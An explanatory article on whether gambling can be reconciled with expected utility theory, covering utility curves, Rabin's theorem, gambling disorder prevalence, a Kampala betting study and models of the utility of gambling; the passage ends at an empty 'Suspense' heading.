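# Gambling, risk-seeking and expected utility: can human preferences be modelled as utility maximisation?

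## Expected utility and the problem that gambling poses

Gambling means staking something of value on an uncertain event in the hope of winning something worth more. Casinos, lotteries and bookmakers set their terms so that their customers lose money as a group, and the odds are usually public. Expected utility theory, the standard account of choice under uncertainty in economics and much of philosophy, holds that a person choosing among risky options acts as if she assigned every possible outcome a number, its utility, and picked the option with the highest average utility. Gambling appears to contradict this theory, but whether it does depends on what the utilities are assigned to and how much the theory's defenders claim for it.

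### Expected value

An American roulette wheel has 38 pockets, of which 18 are red, 18 black and two green. A player who puts $10 on red wins $10 with probability 18/38 and loses $10 with probability 20/38. The expected value of a bet is its average money result, each result weighted by its probability:

(18/38 × $10) − (20/38 × $10) ≈ −$0.53

A bet with a negative expected value for the player is a losing bet. The expected loss of 53 cents on a $10 spin is an average, and a player can easily finish an evening ahead. She still has about a 27% chance of being up after 100 spins, but the chance is below 5% after 1,000. The laws of large numbers explain this fall, since the average result per spin almost certainly settles near the expected value as the spins add up. Some writers have used this fact to argue that people ought to choose by averages. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative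 Theories of Rational Choice* sets out the main objections, including that people choose a career or a spouse only a few times in their lives. That objection has little force at a roulette table, where the same bet is on offer every minute or so.

### Expected utility

In 1738 the mathematician Daniel Bernoulli argued that an extra coin is worth less to a rich man than to a poor one. His example was a lottery ticket with an even chance of 20,000 ducats and an even chance of nothing. Its expected value is 10,000 ducats, yet only the rich man has good reason to pay 9,000 for it. What the two men should compare, on Bernoulli's view, is the worth to them of the possible results. The expected utility of an act A is then the average of the utilities of its outcomes, each weighted by its probability given the act:

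EU(A) = Σ P(outcome, given A) × U(outcome)

Suppose a player owns $100 and her utility is the square root of her wealth. If she keeps her money, her utility is 10. If she puts $10 on red, her expected utility is 18/38 × √110 + 20/38 × √90, or about 9.96, which is the utility of owning $99.22. The bet is as bad for her as throwing away 78 cents. About 53 of those cents are the expected loss, and the other 25 are due to the uncertainty.

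A person who prefers a sure sum to a bet with the same expected value is risk-averse, and one who prefers the bet is risk-seeking. The square-root player is risk-averse because her utility curve is concave, meaning that it flattens as wealth grows, so losing $10 lowers her utility more than gaining $10 raises it. Anyone who bets on red knowing the odds is risk-seeking in that choice. She prefers the bet to a sure $0, so she must also prefer it to a sure loss of 53 cents, which is the bet's expected value. The term "risk-seeking" describes her choice but does not explain why she made it.

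### What the theorem proves

Bernoulli simply assumed that utilities exist. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in 1944 how to derive them from preferences among lotteries, where a lottery is any list of prizes with a probability for each. Abram Demski, writing on the Alignment Forum, gives the four conditions (axioms) that the preferences have to meet. In plain words:

- Completeness: faced with any two lotteries, the person prefers one of them or is indifferent.
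- Transitivity: if she likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, she likes A at least as much as C.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C in her ranking, some mixture of a chance at A and a chance at C is exactly as good to her as B.
- Independence: if she prefers A to B, she also prefers a ticket that gives A with some probability to a ticket that gives B with the same probability and is otherwise identical. (Experimenters have found regular violations of this one.)

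If a person's preferences satisfy all four axioms, then there is a utility function, a rule giving each outcome a number, such that she always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. To construct it, we assign 1 to the best prize and 0 to the worst. By continuity, any prize in between is exactly as good to her as a lottery that gives the best prize with some probability p and the worst prize otherwise, and we let p be the utility of that prize. By independence, we can then replace every prize in a complicated lottery with its matching lottery. This leaves a single chance of the best prize, which equals the original lottery's expected utility.

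Say the prizes are $0, $400 and $1,000, and she is indifferent between $400 for certain and a 60% chance of $1,000. Then $400 has a utility of 0.6. Nobody has asked her how happy $400 would make her. The number records a trade-off between chances, and it would be the same for someone who took no pleasure in money at all. (It also shows that she is risk-averse here, since the 60% chance has an expected value of $600.)

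The choice of 0 and 1 is arbitrary, as it is on a thermometer, but the spacing in between is not. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry illustrates this with an umbrella and a 60% chance of rain. If a dry walk with the umbrella has a utility of 5, a wet walk 0, and a dry walk without the umbrella 10, then taking the umbrella has the higher expected utility, 5 against 4. If the utilities are instead 4, 2 and 8, the three outcomes stay in the same order, but leaving the umbrella at home now has the higher expected utility, 4.4 against 4. So a utility function carries information about attitudes to risk as well as ranking outcomes.

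The theorem applies only if preferences satisfy the axioms, though people often read more into it. It does not establish that anyone's preferences satisfy them, or that rational preferences must. Several philosophers have stressed that it also leaves open whether a person whose choices fit the formula has a utility function in any deeper sense. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, the same preferences that fit expected utility with well-behaved beliefs also fit some other rule with badly behaved beliefs, so the fit alone cannot settle which description is true. The axioms also do not specify what counts as an outcome, so von Neumann and Morgenstern's prizes can be dollars, bananas or death.

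### Describing, prescribing and interpreting

Economists mostly use expected utility to describe, or at least predict, people's choices, without claiming that people actually calculate it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Descriptive Decision Theory* treats the version with subjective probabilities as the canonical theory of choice, then reviews its best-known empirical failures. Many philosophers use the theory to prescribe how people should choose. For them, a gambler who violates an axiom may just be making a mistake, which wouldn't count against the theory.

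Expected utility theory also has an interpretive use, which gets less attention but matters a good deal for gambling. An economist, a regulator or a software program observes a person's choices, fits a utility function to them, and takes the function to describe what the person wants. This use has a different standard from the others, because a model could predict every bet a man places and still be wrong about what he wants, for instance if he is trying to stop.

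### The argument from gambling

Written out, the argument against utility maximisation runs as follows.

1. Some people place losing bets.
2. Some of them know that the bets are losing bets.
3. Nobody who maximises X would knowingly place a losing bet.
4. So some people do not maximise X.

Everything turns on what goes in for X. Three claims are worth separating, from the strongest to the weakest:

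- (A) People maximise expected money.
- (B) People maximise the expected utility of their final wealth, with one concave utility function.
- (C) People's choices fit expected utility over some description of the outcomes.

Claim A is a special case of claim B because a straight line is a limiting case of a concave curve, and B is a special case of claim C because final wealth is one way to describe outcomes.

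The first premise is secure, because a large share of the population gambles. Tran, Wardle and colleagues (2024), in *The prevalence of gambling and problematic gambling*, pooled surveys from 68 countries and territories and estimated that 46.2% of adults had gambled in the previous year. They also cite a forecast that gamblers' total losses would reach $531 billion by 2025. The Gambling Commission's *Gambling Survey for Great Britain* (2026), based on 20,775 adults, found that 59% had gambled in the past year, or 40% excluding those who only entered lottery draws. The Commission, which regulates the British industry, concedes that a survey about gambling can over-represent gamblers, but no plausible correction would make gambling rare.

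The second premise is more open to objection. Someone who believes that red is due does not think she is placing a losing bet, and her choice may be a reasonable way to maximise money given that false belief. Gamblers report both financial and non-financial motives. According to the Gambling Commission's *Commission publishes third annual Gambling Survey for Great Britain* (2026), 84% cited the chance of winning big money, 69% fun, 57% making money and 53% excitement. Many of the 57% may misjudge their prospects. But "people maximise expected money" is a general claim, so one player who knows the odds and backs red anyway is enough to refute it, and such players certainly exist.

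For A, the third premise is true by definition. A maximiser of expected money compares −$0.53 with $0 and walks away.

One step of mathematics shows that B rules out the bet. On a concave curve, the average utility of two wealth levels is never higher than the utility of their average. A player who backs red ends up 53 cents poorer on average, so the expected utility of the bet is at most the utility of being 53 cents poorer. That is below the utility of not betting, as long as she prefers more money to less. This holds for every concave function and every level of wealth, so B is refuted if a person takes even one bet that she knows loses money on average. This doesn't show which part of B is wrong, though. B assumes that only final wealth matters, that one function covers all of a person's choices, that the function is concave, and that the expected utility formula holds with the stated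 probabilities. Giving up any one of these assumptions might be enough to allow the bet.

For C, the third premise is false. A player can bet on red and satisfy all four axioms if her utility curve for money steepens somewhere, or if she counts an hour at the table as part of what she is buying. Describing outcomes more finely in this way is legitimate. The statistician Leonard Savage's 1954 theory, which derives both probabilities and utilities from preferences, requires outcomes whose value does not depend on circumstances. In the encyclopedia's illustration of his theory, "I have a bathing suit" does not qualify as an outcome, because its value depends on whether the outing is to the beach or to the tennis courts.

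If the modeller may invent a new outcome after each choice ("losing $10 on a Tuesday"), every sequence of choices fits and C has no content. C is worth discussing only if the modeller first fixes the description of outcomes, on grounds other than the choice to be explained, and then uses the same utilities for later choices. Under those restrictions, a single $10 bet on red cannot refute C, but a pattern of choices can. Examples are a preference that reverses when neither the outcomes nor the information have changed, and a set of choices among lotteries that no single assignment of utilities can fit.

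### Gambling disorder

Some gamblers go on until the losses have wrecked their lives. The fifth edition of the American Psychiatric Association's *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders*, usually called DSM-5, defines gambling disorder as persistent and recurrent problematic gambling that leads to significant impairment or distress. For the diagnosis a person must meet at least four of nine criteria within 12 months, and a manic episode must not explain the behaviour better. In shortened form, the person:

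1. needs to stake more and more money to get the same excitement;
2. is restless or irritable when trying to cut down or stop;
3. has tried repeatedly to control, reduce or stop gambling, and failed;
4. is often preoccupied with gambling;
5. often gambles when distressed;
6. often returns another day to win back losses ("chasing");
7. lies to hide how much he or she gambles;
8. has put at risk or lost an important relationship, job or opportunity because of gambling;
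9. relies on others for money to relieve a desperate situation that gambling caused.

Estimates of the disorder's prevalence depend heavily on the method. Tran and colleagues put problematic gambling at 1.41% of adults worldwide (95% confidence interval 1.06 to 1.84%). That figure is based on cut-off scores in screening questionnaires, which indicate a substantial risk of harm but are not a clinical diagnosis. *Psychiatric morbidity and gambling disorder* (Galeazzi, Marchi and Castagnini, 2025) reviewed population surveys, and those that applied the manual's own criteria found lifetime rates between 0.4 and 2.7%. The 2025 edition of the Gambling Commission's *Gambling Survey for Great Britain* found that 2.4% of adults, about 1.3 million people, reached the problem-gambling score on a nine-item questionnaire. The industry's trade body thinks this is far too high. Its spokesperson, in the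 Racing Post's *Industry body reiterates concerns that official statistics for gambling produce 'inflated' figures*, cited 0.7% for England from a National Health Service survey. The Commission's figure may be too high because a gambling survey can over-recruit gamblers, and the health survey's may be too low because people admit to less in front of an interviewer. Around 1 or 2% of adults seems a fair estimate.

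A defender of C can explain an occasional bet, at 53 cents a spin, by a modest taste for the game or for the hope of winning. Explaining a man who has lost his job and borrowed from his family to keep playing requires a much stronger taste. *A roadmap for transformative translational research on gambling disorder in the UK* (Hynes, Bowden-Jones and colleagues, 2025) treats persistence in the face of such losses, the eighth criterion, as the behavioural mark of compulsion. However, heavy losses alone do not settle the question of utility. Mountaineers lose fingers and marriages to their sport, and most people conclude that they care a great deal about climbing.

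Failed attempts to stop are harder to reconcile with expected utility. A person who resolves on Sunday to stay away from the casino, goes on Friday, and resolves again the next Sunday seems to rank the same two outcomes in opposite ways, and no single utility function over those outcomes can represent both rankings. Not every case of the disorder involves this conflict, since diagnosis requires only four of nine criteria and two people can both have it without sharing any. Many of these gamblers seek support, which is evidence against the sceptical view that their resolutions are only talk and the bet on Friday shows their real preference. In the Gambling Commission's survey, 47.3% of those above the problem-gambling score had sought support because of their gambling, compared with 0.8% of gamblers who scored zero. This support includes food banks as well as gambling services, so the share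 looking for help to stop was smaller than 47.3%.

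## Risk-seeking as a curve in the utility of money

The concave curve is the easiest part of claim B to give up, since the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms do not require it. A utility curve can also be convex, so that each extra dollar adds more utility than the one before. Suppose a player has $100 and her utility is the square of her wealth. Keeping the money gives her a utility of 10,000, while betting it all on red gives her an expected utility of 18/38 × 200², or about 18,947. So she bets, even though she loses $5.26 on average.

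She would still turn down some losing bets. With $10 on red, her expected utility is 18/38 × 110² + 20/38 × 90², or about 9,995, which is slightly less than if she keeps the money. The benefit she gets from the uncertainty grows with the square of the stake, while the expected loss grows only in proportion to it, so the bet becomes worth taking at about $10.53. Any smooth utility curve is nearly straight over a short enough stretch, and on a straight line only the expected loss matters. Convexity is therefore a reason to take bets that could change one's wealth a good deal.

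### Friedman and Savage

Many people who gamble also insure their houses. People buy insurance to get rid of a risk, and they lose money on it on average because premiums cover the insurer's costs as well as the claims. In 1948 Milton Friedman and Leonard Savage proposed a single utility curve to explain both gambling and insurance. It is concave at low wealth, convex in the middle and concave again at high wealth. Appelbaum and Katz report in *Market Constraints as a Rationale for the Friedman-Savage Utility Function* that economists generally accepted this explanation.

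The writer George Szpiro illustrates this kind of curve with Bob, a lower-middle-class worker. Between $30,000 and $35,000, each dollar is worth more to Bob than the last because it brings him closer to the middle class. Above $35,000 he is in the middle class, and the curve flattens. Bob insures his belongings because a calamity would push him into poverty, where the curve is concave and each further loss hurts more. He buys lottery tickets because a prize would carry him across the convex stretch. Social class gives at least some reason, apart from the gambling itself, to expect the curve to bend there.

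Harry Markowitz objected in 1952 that the curve makes strange predictions about people with other levels of wealth. With $32,500, Bob would welcome a coin toss that left him with either $30,000 or $35,000. With $34,900, he would refuse even fairly priced insurance against a loss of $4,900, because both possible results lie on the convex stretch. People far below or far above that stretch would never buy a lottery ticket, though poor and rich people both do.

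To remedy this, Markowitz measured outcomes as gains and losses from a person's customary wealth, which is usually her present wealth. His curve is convex for modest gains, which gives people at every level of wealth a reason to buy lottery tickets, and it flattens for very large gains. It is concave for modest losses, which explains why people buy insurance. Losses count for more than gains of the same size, so people refuse Bob's coin toss. Markowitz also assumed that utility has an upper and a lower bound, according to the abstract of an Oxford Mathematical Institute talk on the paper. The idea of customary wealth carried over into *prospect theory*, a later model in which people value changes from a reference point, according to *The Birth of Portfolio Theory* (2024).

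Markowitz keeps the expected utility formula but gives up the assumption that only final wealth matters. In his model, two people who end the day with $35,000 can get different utility from it because one started with $30,000 and the other with $40,000.

### Indivisible purchases

Yew-Kwang Ng gave a more concrete reason for a bend in 1965, namely that some goods cannot be bought in pieces. Take a woman who has $1,000 and wants a motorcycle that costs $2,000. Her utility is her wealth in thousands of dollars, plus 1.5 if her wealth reaches $2,000. Keeping the money gives her a utility of 1. Staking all of it on red gives

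18/38 × (2 + 1.5) + 20/38 × 0 ≈ 1.66

The bet costs her about $53 on average, but it is still a much better choice. She would even accept a 29% chance of doubling her money.

She does not always seek risk, though. A $500 bet on red cannot get her to $2,000, and its expected utility is 0.97, so she refuses it. Suppose she later has $2,100, including the motorcycle, and faces a 5% chance of losing $1,000. Her expected utility is 3.475 if she does nothing and 3.5 if she pays $100 for full insurance, so she buys the insurance even though it costs twice the expected loss. The same utilities lead her to gamble at one level of wealth and buy insurance at another.

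### Saving and borrowing instead

Instead of gambling, she could save up. Martin Bailey, Mancur Olson and Paul Wonnacott raised this objection to Friedman and Savage in 1980. If a person's utility for a year's spending has a convex stretch, she would prefer a mixture of lean and good years to the same middling year every time. She can get that mixture by gambling, but also by saving in the lean years and spending in the good ones, which avoids the house edge.

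*Intertemporal Substitution and Gambling for Long-Lived Agents* supports the objection for a person who plans over an unlimited future. If the interest rate equals her rate of time preference (the rate at which she discounts later satisfaction), she does strictly better by borrowing and lending than by taking any bet that loses money on average.

Hartley and Farrell (2002), in *Can expected utility theory explain gambling?*, replied that people would still want to gamble. Even when the two rates are equal, a person with a partly convex curve wants to gamble unless her income is one of a finite set of values. The different horizons probably explain the different results. Ten years' income divides exactly into lean and good years only at certain incomes, and at any other income a gamble can settle what happens to the remainder. Hartley and Farrell also found that gambling can persist when the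 interest rate on borrowing is above her rate of time preference and the rate on saving is below it, because borrowing is then too expensive and saving earns too little.

That describes many people in Kampala, the capital of Uganda. *Gambling, Saving, and Lumpy Liquidity Needs* (Herskowitz, 2021) studied 1,708 men there who regularly bet on sport, most of them living at or below the poverty line. They predict the results of several football matches on one ticket, which pays only if every prediction is right. A typical ticket costs $0.35 and has a 0.35% chance of paying $55, so it returns about 55% of its price on average. When asked their main reason for betting, 79% of the men said money and 15% said fun. In one part of the study, interviewers asked how the men expected to pay for a large purchase they had in mind. A quarter named betting as a likely source of the money, about as many as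 named any kind of credit.

In theory, saving is far better than betting. The men bet $3.44 a week on average, and saving that money instead would give them $55 after 16 weeks. If they spent it on typical tickets, they would have about a 42% chance of winning even once in that time. But 55% of the men feared theft at home, and moneylenders typically charged 50% interest on a six-month loan.

Herskowitz ran three experiments to test whether the men bet because they needed a lump sum. Interviewers offered each man a choice between cash and a few betting tickets with the matches already filled in, which took away much of the fun.

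- In a two-month study of 957 men, some received a wooden saving box, nailed shut, at random. A month later, the box had made them about 14 percentage points less likely to take the maximum number of tickets.
- Interviewers talked to some men about the purchase they wanted just before offering the tickets. This raised the share taking the maximum by 7 points, from 42%. Among men who had most trouble saving, it rose by 11 points.
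- Some men first worked through a short budget with the interviewer. Those who discovered that they could save more than they had thought became 27 points less likely to take the maximum.

These results are hard to explain by a pure taste for betting, since reminding a man that he needs a motorcycle does not make betting on football more exciting. Winners also spent their money as the theory implies. Winning a week's income made the men who had the most trouble saving 7 percentage points more likely to make a single purchase of at least that amount, but had no clear effect on the good savers.

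The evidence is weaker on how much of the betting this motive explains. The saving boxes had no statistically detectable effect on how much the men reported spending on bets. The cash on offer was also close to the tickets' expected value, so the experiments measured demand for a roughly fair bet, whereas the men's everyday tickets lose 45% of the stake on average. Many men also took the maximum number of tickets without any reminder. The need for a lump sum seems to be a real motive for betting in Kampala, but probably one of several.

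In *Do consumers gamble to convexify?*, Crossley, Low and Smith (2016) found some evidence for the same motive in a richer country, the United Kingdom. They compared how people spent gambling wins and other windfalls. Extra money had a larger effect on purchases of durable goods, such as cars and appliances, when it came from gambling, but only among people who probably had difficulty borrowing. This is only indirect evidence of why people bet, because someone who gambled for fun might spend a win the same way.

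### One large bet or many small ones

The motive also has consequences for how people should play. If the woman who wants a motorcycle stakes her $1,000 on one spin, she doubles it with a probability of 47%. She could instead bet $10 at a time until she has $2,000 or nothing. Her chance of success is then

1 / (1 + (20/18)¹⁰⁰)

or about one in 38,000. The exponent is the number of $10 stakes in $1,000, and larger stakes make it smaller.

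| Stake per spin | Chance of reaching $2,000 | Average number of spins | Expected utility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $1,000 | 47% | 1 | 1.66 |
| $500 | 45% | 4 | 1.57 |
| $100 | 26% | 92 | 0.90 |
| $50 | 11% | 298 | 0.38 |
| $10 | 0.003% | 1,900 | 0.0001 |

The casino keeps about 5% of every dollar staked, including money the player has staked before. At $10 a spin, she stakes about $19,000 in total on average, so her expected loss is nearly her whole $1,000. Even at $100 a spin, she would do better to keep her money. A person who wants one large win should therefore make a single large bet. Someone who spends three hours at a slot machine, making hundreds of small bets and staking the winnings again, is doing nearly the opposite.

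A sequence of bets, however long, is also unacceptable to someone who maximises expected utility if each bet in it is unacceptable on its own, as the economist Paul Samuelson pointed out in *Risk and Uncertainty*. For our motorcycle buyer, a $10 bet on red is worth making on its own only when she already has $1,990.

A defender of the curve can reply that boldness depends on the size of the prize as well as the stake. A $2 lottery ticket offers a small chance of crossing the convex stretch in one jump. If it loses, the buyer's wealth has hardly changed, so she has the same reason to buy another next week. This seems right, and it also applies to the football tickets in Kampala. Other repeated bets can also make sense up to a point. Kaivanto (2017) analysed a person who faces an indivisible choice and makes a side bet, then another if the first one loses. The best stake and the benefit both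 fall sharply from round to round, until there is no reason to go on. This analysis therefore doesn't explain why a gambler would raise her stakes after losing.

### Rabin's theorem

*Risk Aversion and Expected-Utility Theory*, a 2000 paper by the economist Matthew Rabin, proves a result that its abstract states in general terms: for any concave utility function of wealth, even slight risk aversion over modest stakes implies absurd risk aversion over large ones.

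A LessWrong post, *Risk aversion does not explain people's betting behaviours*, gives the example of Neville, who turns down an even chance of winning $55 or losing $50, and would do so at any level of wealth up to $20,000. The $55 above his current wealth must therefore be worth no more to him than the $50 below it. On a concave curve, a dollar at the top of that $105 range is worth at most 10/11 as much as one at the bottom. The same holds for the next $105, and the one after that, so the value of a dollar shrinks geometrically.

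Suppose Neville has $15,000, and a dollar at that level has a utility of 1. His next $5,040 add at most 1,143 to his utility, and every dollar after that adds less than 0.012, so winning $150,000 would add less than 2,883. Each dollar is worth more to him as his wealth falls, and losing $1,500 would lower his utility by at least 2,937. He must therefore refuse an even chance of winning $150,000 or losing $1,500, although hardly anyone who declined the first bet would decline this one.

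The same argument applies in reverse to someone who seeks small risks. A utility curve that makes her accept small losing bets over a wide range of wealth also makes her accept ruinous ones. Suppose she would put $10 on red at every level of wealth from $10 to $1,990. Each $10 step must then be worth at least 20/18 times the step below it. Over 100 steps these increases multiply to about 38,000, so if she has $1,000, she must also be willing to stake all of it on a roughly one-in-38,000 chance of doubling it.

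Some commenters on the post attacked the premise. One argued that nobody would stand by Neville's refusal after seeing the bet as a choice between $15,000 and an even chance of $14,950 or $15,055. Others suspected that anyone offering such a favourable bet had rigged it. These replies may save concave utility as advice, but the curve still does not explain why people are actually reluctant to take small bets. A stronger reply is that many rival theories have the same problem. Safra and Segal (2008) showed in *Calibration Results for Non‐Expected Utility Theories* that similar arguments apply to a broad range of them, so changing the formula does not solve the problem by itself.

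Markowitz's move to gains and losses avoids the theorem. If Neville's utilities attach to winning $55 and losing $50, his refusals at $15,000 and at $19,000 involve the same two numbers, so the second refusal puts no further constraint on his utilities. The same is true of the player who bets $10 on red at every level of wealth. For her to accept, though, winning $10 must add at least 20/18 as much utility as losing $10 takes away. On Markowitz's curve, a loss takes away more utility than a gain of the same size adds, so she should refuse the bet.

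## Enjoyment of gambling as part of what is chosen

The curves in the previous section assign utility only to money, and they don't explain well why a player would keep putting $10 on red whatever her wealth. A simpler explanation is that she likes to play. Many of the gamblers in the British survey gave fun as a reason, and few people think it irrational to spend money on a cinema ticket. The *utility of gambling* is the value a person gets from gambling itself, apart from the money won or lost. The idea seems obvious, but it is hard to fit into expected utility theory.

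### Why the axioms leave it out

Von Neumann and Morgenstern warned that a "specific utility of gambling" leads to contradiction at their level of analysis, and added in a footnote that anybody who had seriously tried to axiomatise the concept would probably agree. Their axioms treat a lottery as only a list of prizes and chances. A single draw with a 25% chance of $40 is the same lottery as two coin tosses that pay $40 only if both come up heads, so the axioms don't allow someone to prefer the tosses because she enjoys them. The method for constructing utilities also depends on this, because it replaces each prize with an equally good lottery, and the replacement would change the value of the whole if extra gambling were worth something in itself.

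Harsanyi (1987), in *Von Neumann-Morgenstern Utilities, Risk Taking, and Welfare*, argued that people had often misinterpreted these utilities because they overlooked the distinction between the utility of outcomes and the utility of a process. The theory covers only outcomes. On his reading, a convex utility curve means that a person wants a large sum badly enough to take chances for it, as the motorcycle buyer does, even if she hates the spin itself.

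### Measuring it with sailors and students

Royden, Suppes and Walsh (1959), in *A Model for the Experimental Measurement of the Utility of Gambling*, made what they believed was the first systematic attempt to measure the missing quantity. They considered bets that pay x or y with equal chances, and assumed that a person values such a bet at

(x + y)/2 + φ(x, y)

where φ is the utility of gambling in cents. To find φ, they looked for the sure sum that a person found exactly as good as the bet, and subtracted the bet's expected value. Say she is indifferent between 8 cents for certain and an even chance of winning 30 cents or losing 20. The bet has an expected value of 5 cents, so φ is 3 cents.

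Eight sailors and eight Stanford students took part, each with $2 of playing credit. They threw a die with nonsense syllables on its faces, so that nobody could favour a lucky number. The researchers measured φ for 27 bets, drew a map of it for each person, and used the map to predict the same person's choices between other bets. For the sailors, these predictions were better than those made by assuming that people maximise expected money, but for the students they were worse, even after the researchers left out three who always chose by expected money.

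Hardly anyone had a general taste for gambling. Only two people, both students, had a positive φ for every bet tested, and nobody had a negative φ for every bet. Six of the sailors and three of the students put a high value on gambling when the bets had a large negative average and a medium spread.

It is doubtful that φ measures enjoyment, though. Royden and colleagues noted that anyone who maximises expected utility also fits their formula, because a bend in the utility curve for money also produces a φ. When they compared the two models on the sailors' choices, the curved utility function did better. Their formula is also looser than expected utility, because it gives up the independence axiom. It allows for someone who values every bet at its better result, as if she were bound to win, which no utility curve for money can reproduce.

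### A bonus for gambling

Fishburn (1980), in *A Simple Model for the Utility of Gambling*, kept expected utility for comparisons between one gamble and another, and added a term only where a person compares a gamble with a sure thing. She takes a gamble P rather than a sure sum x if

EU(P) + G(P) > U(x)

where G is the utility of gambling. According to Diecidue, Schmidt and Wakker (2004), in *The Utility of Gambling Reconsidered*, Fishburn's G depends only on how good the gamble is, so two equally good gambles carry the same bonus.

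Conlisk (1993), in *The Utility of Gambling*, gave a risk-averse person a "tiny" bonus for gambling. Take the player from the first section, who has $100 and whose utility is the square root of her wealth, and suppose that a spin is worth 20 cents to her as entertainment. Before counting the entertainment, betting $1 on red is as bad for her as losing about 5.5 cents, so she plays, but betting $10 is as bad as losing 78 cents, so she doesn't. She accepts bets of up to about $3.30, whereas the player with the convex curve took only bets above $10.53. She also still has reason to insure her house, because 20 cents of excitement cannot make up for the risk of losing it. Conlisk showed that the model can also explain why people play lotteries with large prizes.

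### The dominance problem

Diecidue and colleagues worked out what we must give up in expected utility theory to allow a bonus of this kind. In their model, a person values a gamble by the average of a function u over its prizes, and a sure sum x by a different function, v(x). The difference between u and v is the utility of gambling. The independence axiom then has to hold only among gambles.

Suppose a player values a sure x dollars at v(x) = x and a gamble's outcome of x dollars at u(x) = x + 1, so gambling carries a bonus worth $1. A coin flip between $99.90 and $99.80 has an expected value of $99.85, and the bonus makes it worth $100.85 to the player. The player therefore prefers the flip to a sure $100, even though both outcomes pay less than $100.

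This violates *stochastic dominance*, the principle that improving one of a lottery's prizes without changing the chances makes the lottery better. A bonus of any size causes the violation. Consider a gamble that pays $101 with a small probability and $100 otherwise. By dominance, however small that probability is, the gamble is better than a sure $100. As the probability shrinks towards zero, the value of the gamble approaches u(100), so u(100) cannot be lower than v(100). The same argument with $99 in place of $101 shows that u(100) cannot be higher either. The two functions must therefore be equal, which leaves no utility of gambling. Diecidue and colleagues proved that the result also holds for most alternatives to expected utility, including prospect theory. They suspect that von Neumann and Morgenstern had a similar result in mind.

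People sometimes choose dominated bets in casinos. Some roulette players bet the same amount on odd and even at once. On a wheel with 37 pockets, they break even on 36 and lose both stakes on zero, so they can never make a profit. With $5 on each, they lose an average of 27 cents. A $1 bonus for the enjoyment of gambling would explain the bet.

But such cases seem to be rare. *A Context-Dependent Model of the Gambling Effect* (Bleichrodt and Schmidt, 2002) cites a review which found that very few people choose an obviously dominated option. The models with a bonus imply such choices precisely where the dominance is obvious, because a sure sum is compared with a gamble that can only pay less. Laboratory studies also tend to find that people are more cautious when one option is certain, which suggests a dislike of gambling more often than a taste for it.

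### Giving up transitivity instead

Bleichrodt and Schmidt's model preserves dominance. A person uses u for both options when both are risky, and v for both when one is certain. The person therefore uses v to evaluate both a sure $100 and the coin flip between $99.90 and $99.80, and prefers the sure $100.

The cost is transitivity. Let u(x) be x and v(x) the square root of x, and take these options:

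- P is an even chance of $100 or nothing.
- Q is an even chance of $81 or $9.
- R is $30 for certain.

She prefers P to Q because both are risky and P has the higher average, 50 against 45. She prefers Q to R because R is certain, so she compares the average square roots, which are 6 for Q and about 5.48 for R. But she also prefers R to P, because P's average square root is only 5.

Birnbaum and Schmidt (2010), in *Testing transitivity in choice under risk*, looked for such cycles among 127 students and 162 people recruited online. In one set, the options were an even chance of $100, a 90% chance of $50, and $37 for certain. Everyone faced each choice at least twice, to distinguish stable preferences from mistakes. In this set, one student repeated the predicted cycle in the first round and nobody did in the second. Two thirds of the students preferred the 90% chance of $50 to the even chance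 of $100, which somewhat weakens this evidence against the model, because the predicted cycle needs the opposite preference. Still, the researchers concluded that everyone's true preferences could have been transitive.

### Money pumps and paying for excitement

Most theorists regard cyclic preferences as irrational, usually because of the *money-pump argument*. Suppose a woman with the cycle above holds R, the sure $30. A trader offers her Q for R plus 10 cents, then P for Q plus 10 cents, then R for P plus 10 cents. She accepts each trade because she prefers what she is getting. She ends up with R again but has lost 30 cents, and the trader can repeat the process.

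A habitual gambler can look like such a victim. He prefers more money to less, yet he keeps accepting bets that lose him money, and the casino can repeat the offer all night. Some people conclude that his preferences are incoherent.

The comparison fails, at least for a gambler who enjoys the game. The woman in the cycle pays only to get back what she already had, while the gambler pays for an evening's play, much as he might put $20 into a pinball machine. His preference for the play over the money would be cyclic only if he also preferred the money to the play. A gambler who wrongly expects to win has a false belief, but that doesn't make his preferences cyclic.

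This suggests that expected utility can also avoid the dominance problem if we count excitement as part of the outcome. The sure option then gives "$100 and no flip", and the coin flip gives "$99.90 and a flip" or "$99.80 and a flip". If the excitement is worth $1 to the gambler, both results of the flip are better for her than the sure option, so choosing the flip no longer violates dominance. She satisfies the axioms again and is not a counterexample to claim C.

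Le Menestrel (2001), in *A Process Approach to the Utility for Gambling*, objected that the axioms require preferences over every lottery built from the outcomes, including one that gives "$100, with gambling" for certain. Nobody can offer that lottery, because a gamble with a certain result is not a gamble. The objection is sound if the outcome is labelled "gambling", but it seems weaker if the label is "excitement", because a person can have $100 for certain and still feel excited, for example during a football match.

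Le Menestrel himself would keep the outcomes as they are and rank processes separately. He uses the economist Jacob Marschak's example of a mountain climber who prefers a 95% chance of survival to an 80% chance, but also to 100%. Marschak considered these preferences irrational. For Le Menestrel, the climber prefers a higher chance of survival but also prefers a climb with some danger. Le Menestrel requires only that the climber choose a climb if its process and its consequences are both at least as good as those of the alternative. This is enough to predict some choices. For example, if a woman gives up a sure sum for an unfavourable bet on red at roulette, she should still bet if the casino removes a green pocket and improves her chances.

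### When the explanation has content

Claim C has no content if a modeller may redescribe outcomes at will, and appeals to enjoyment make that easy. The woman in the money pump might enjoy swapping lotteries, in which case she is getting something for her money. The psychologist Amos Tversky complained in 1967 that the utility of gambling gave no testable predictions. Diecidue and colleagues show that if the bonus may depend in any way on both the gamble and the sure sum, we can set it after each choice to whatever number makes the model fit, even if the choices form a cycle.

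So the modeller has to limit the bonus beforehand. The philosopher John Broome proposed that two outcomes should count as different only if it is rational to prefer one to the other. Under this rule, excitement probably counts as a difference, but losing $10 on a Tuesday rather than another day does not. But the rule relies on a separate judgement about which preferences are rational, and people may disagree about that. Economists have used more mechanical limits. Conlisk requires the bonus to stay small, Fishburn requires it to be equal for equally good gambles, and Royden and colleagues measured φ on some bets before predicting choices among others.

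If a gambler pays for excitement, we would expect him to look for cheaper ways to get it, such as moving to a table with the same game and a lower minimum bet. Someone who ignores an equally exciting game at half the price is probably not paying for excitement alone. We could also measure the excitement without looking at his bets, but that requires a theory of where it comes from.

### Suspense

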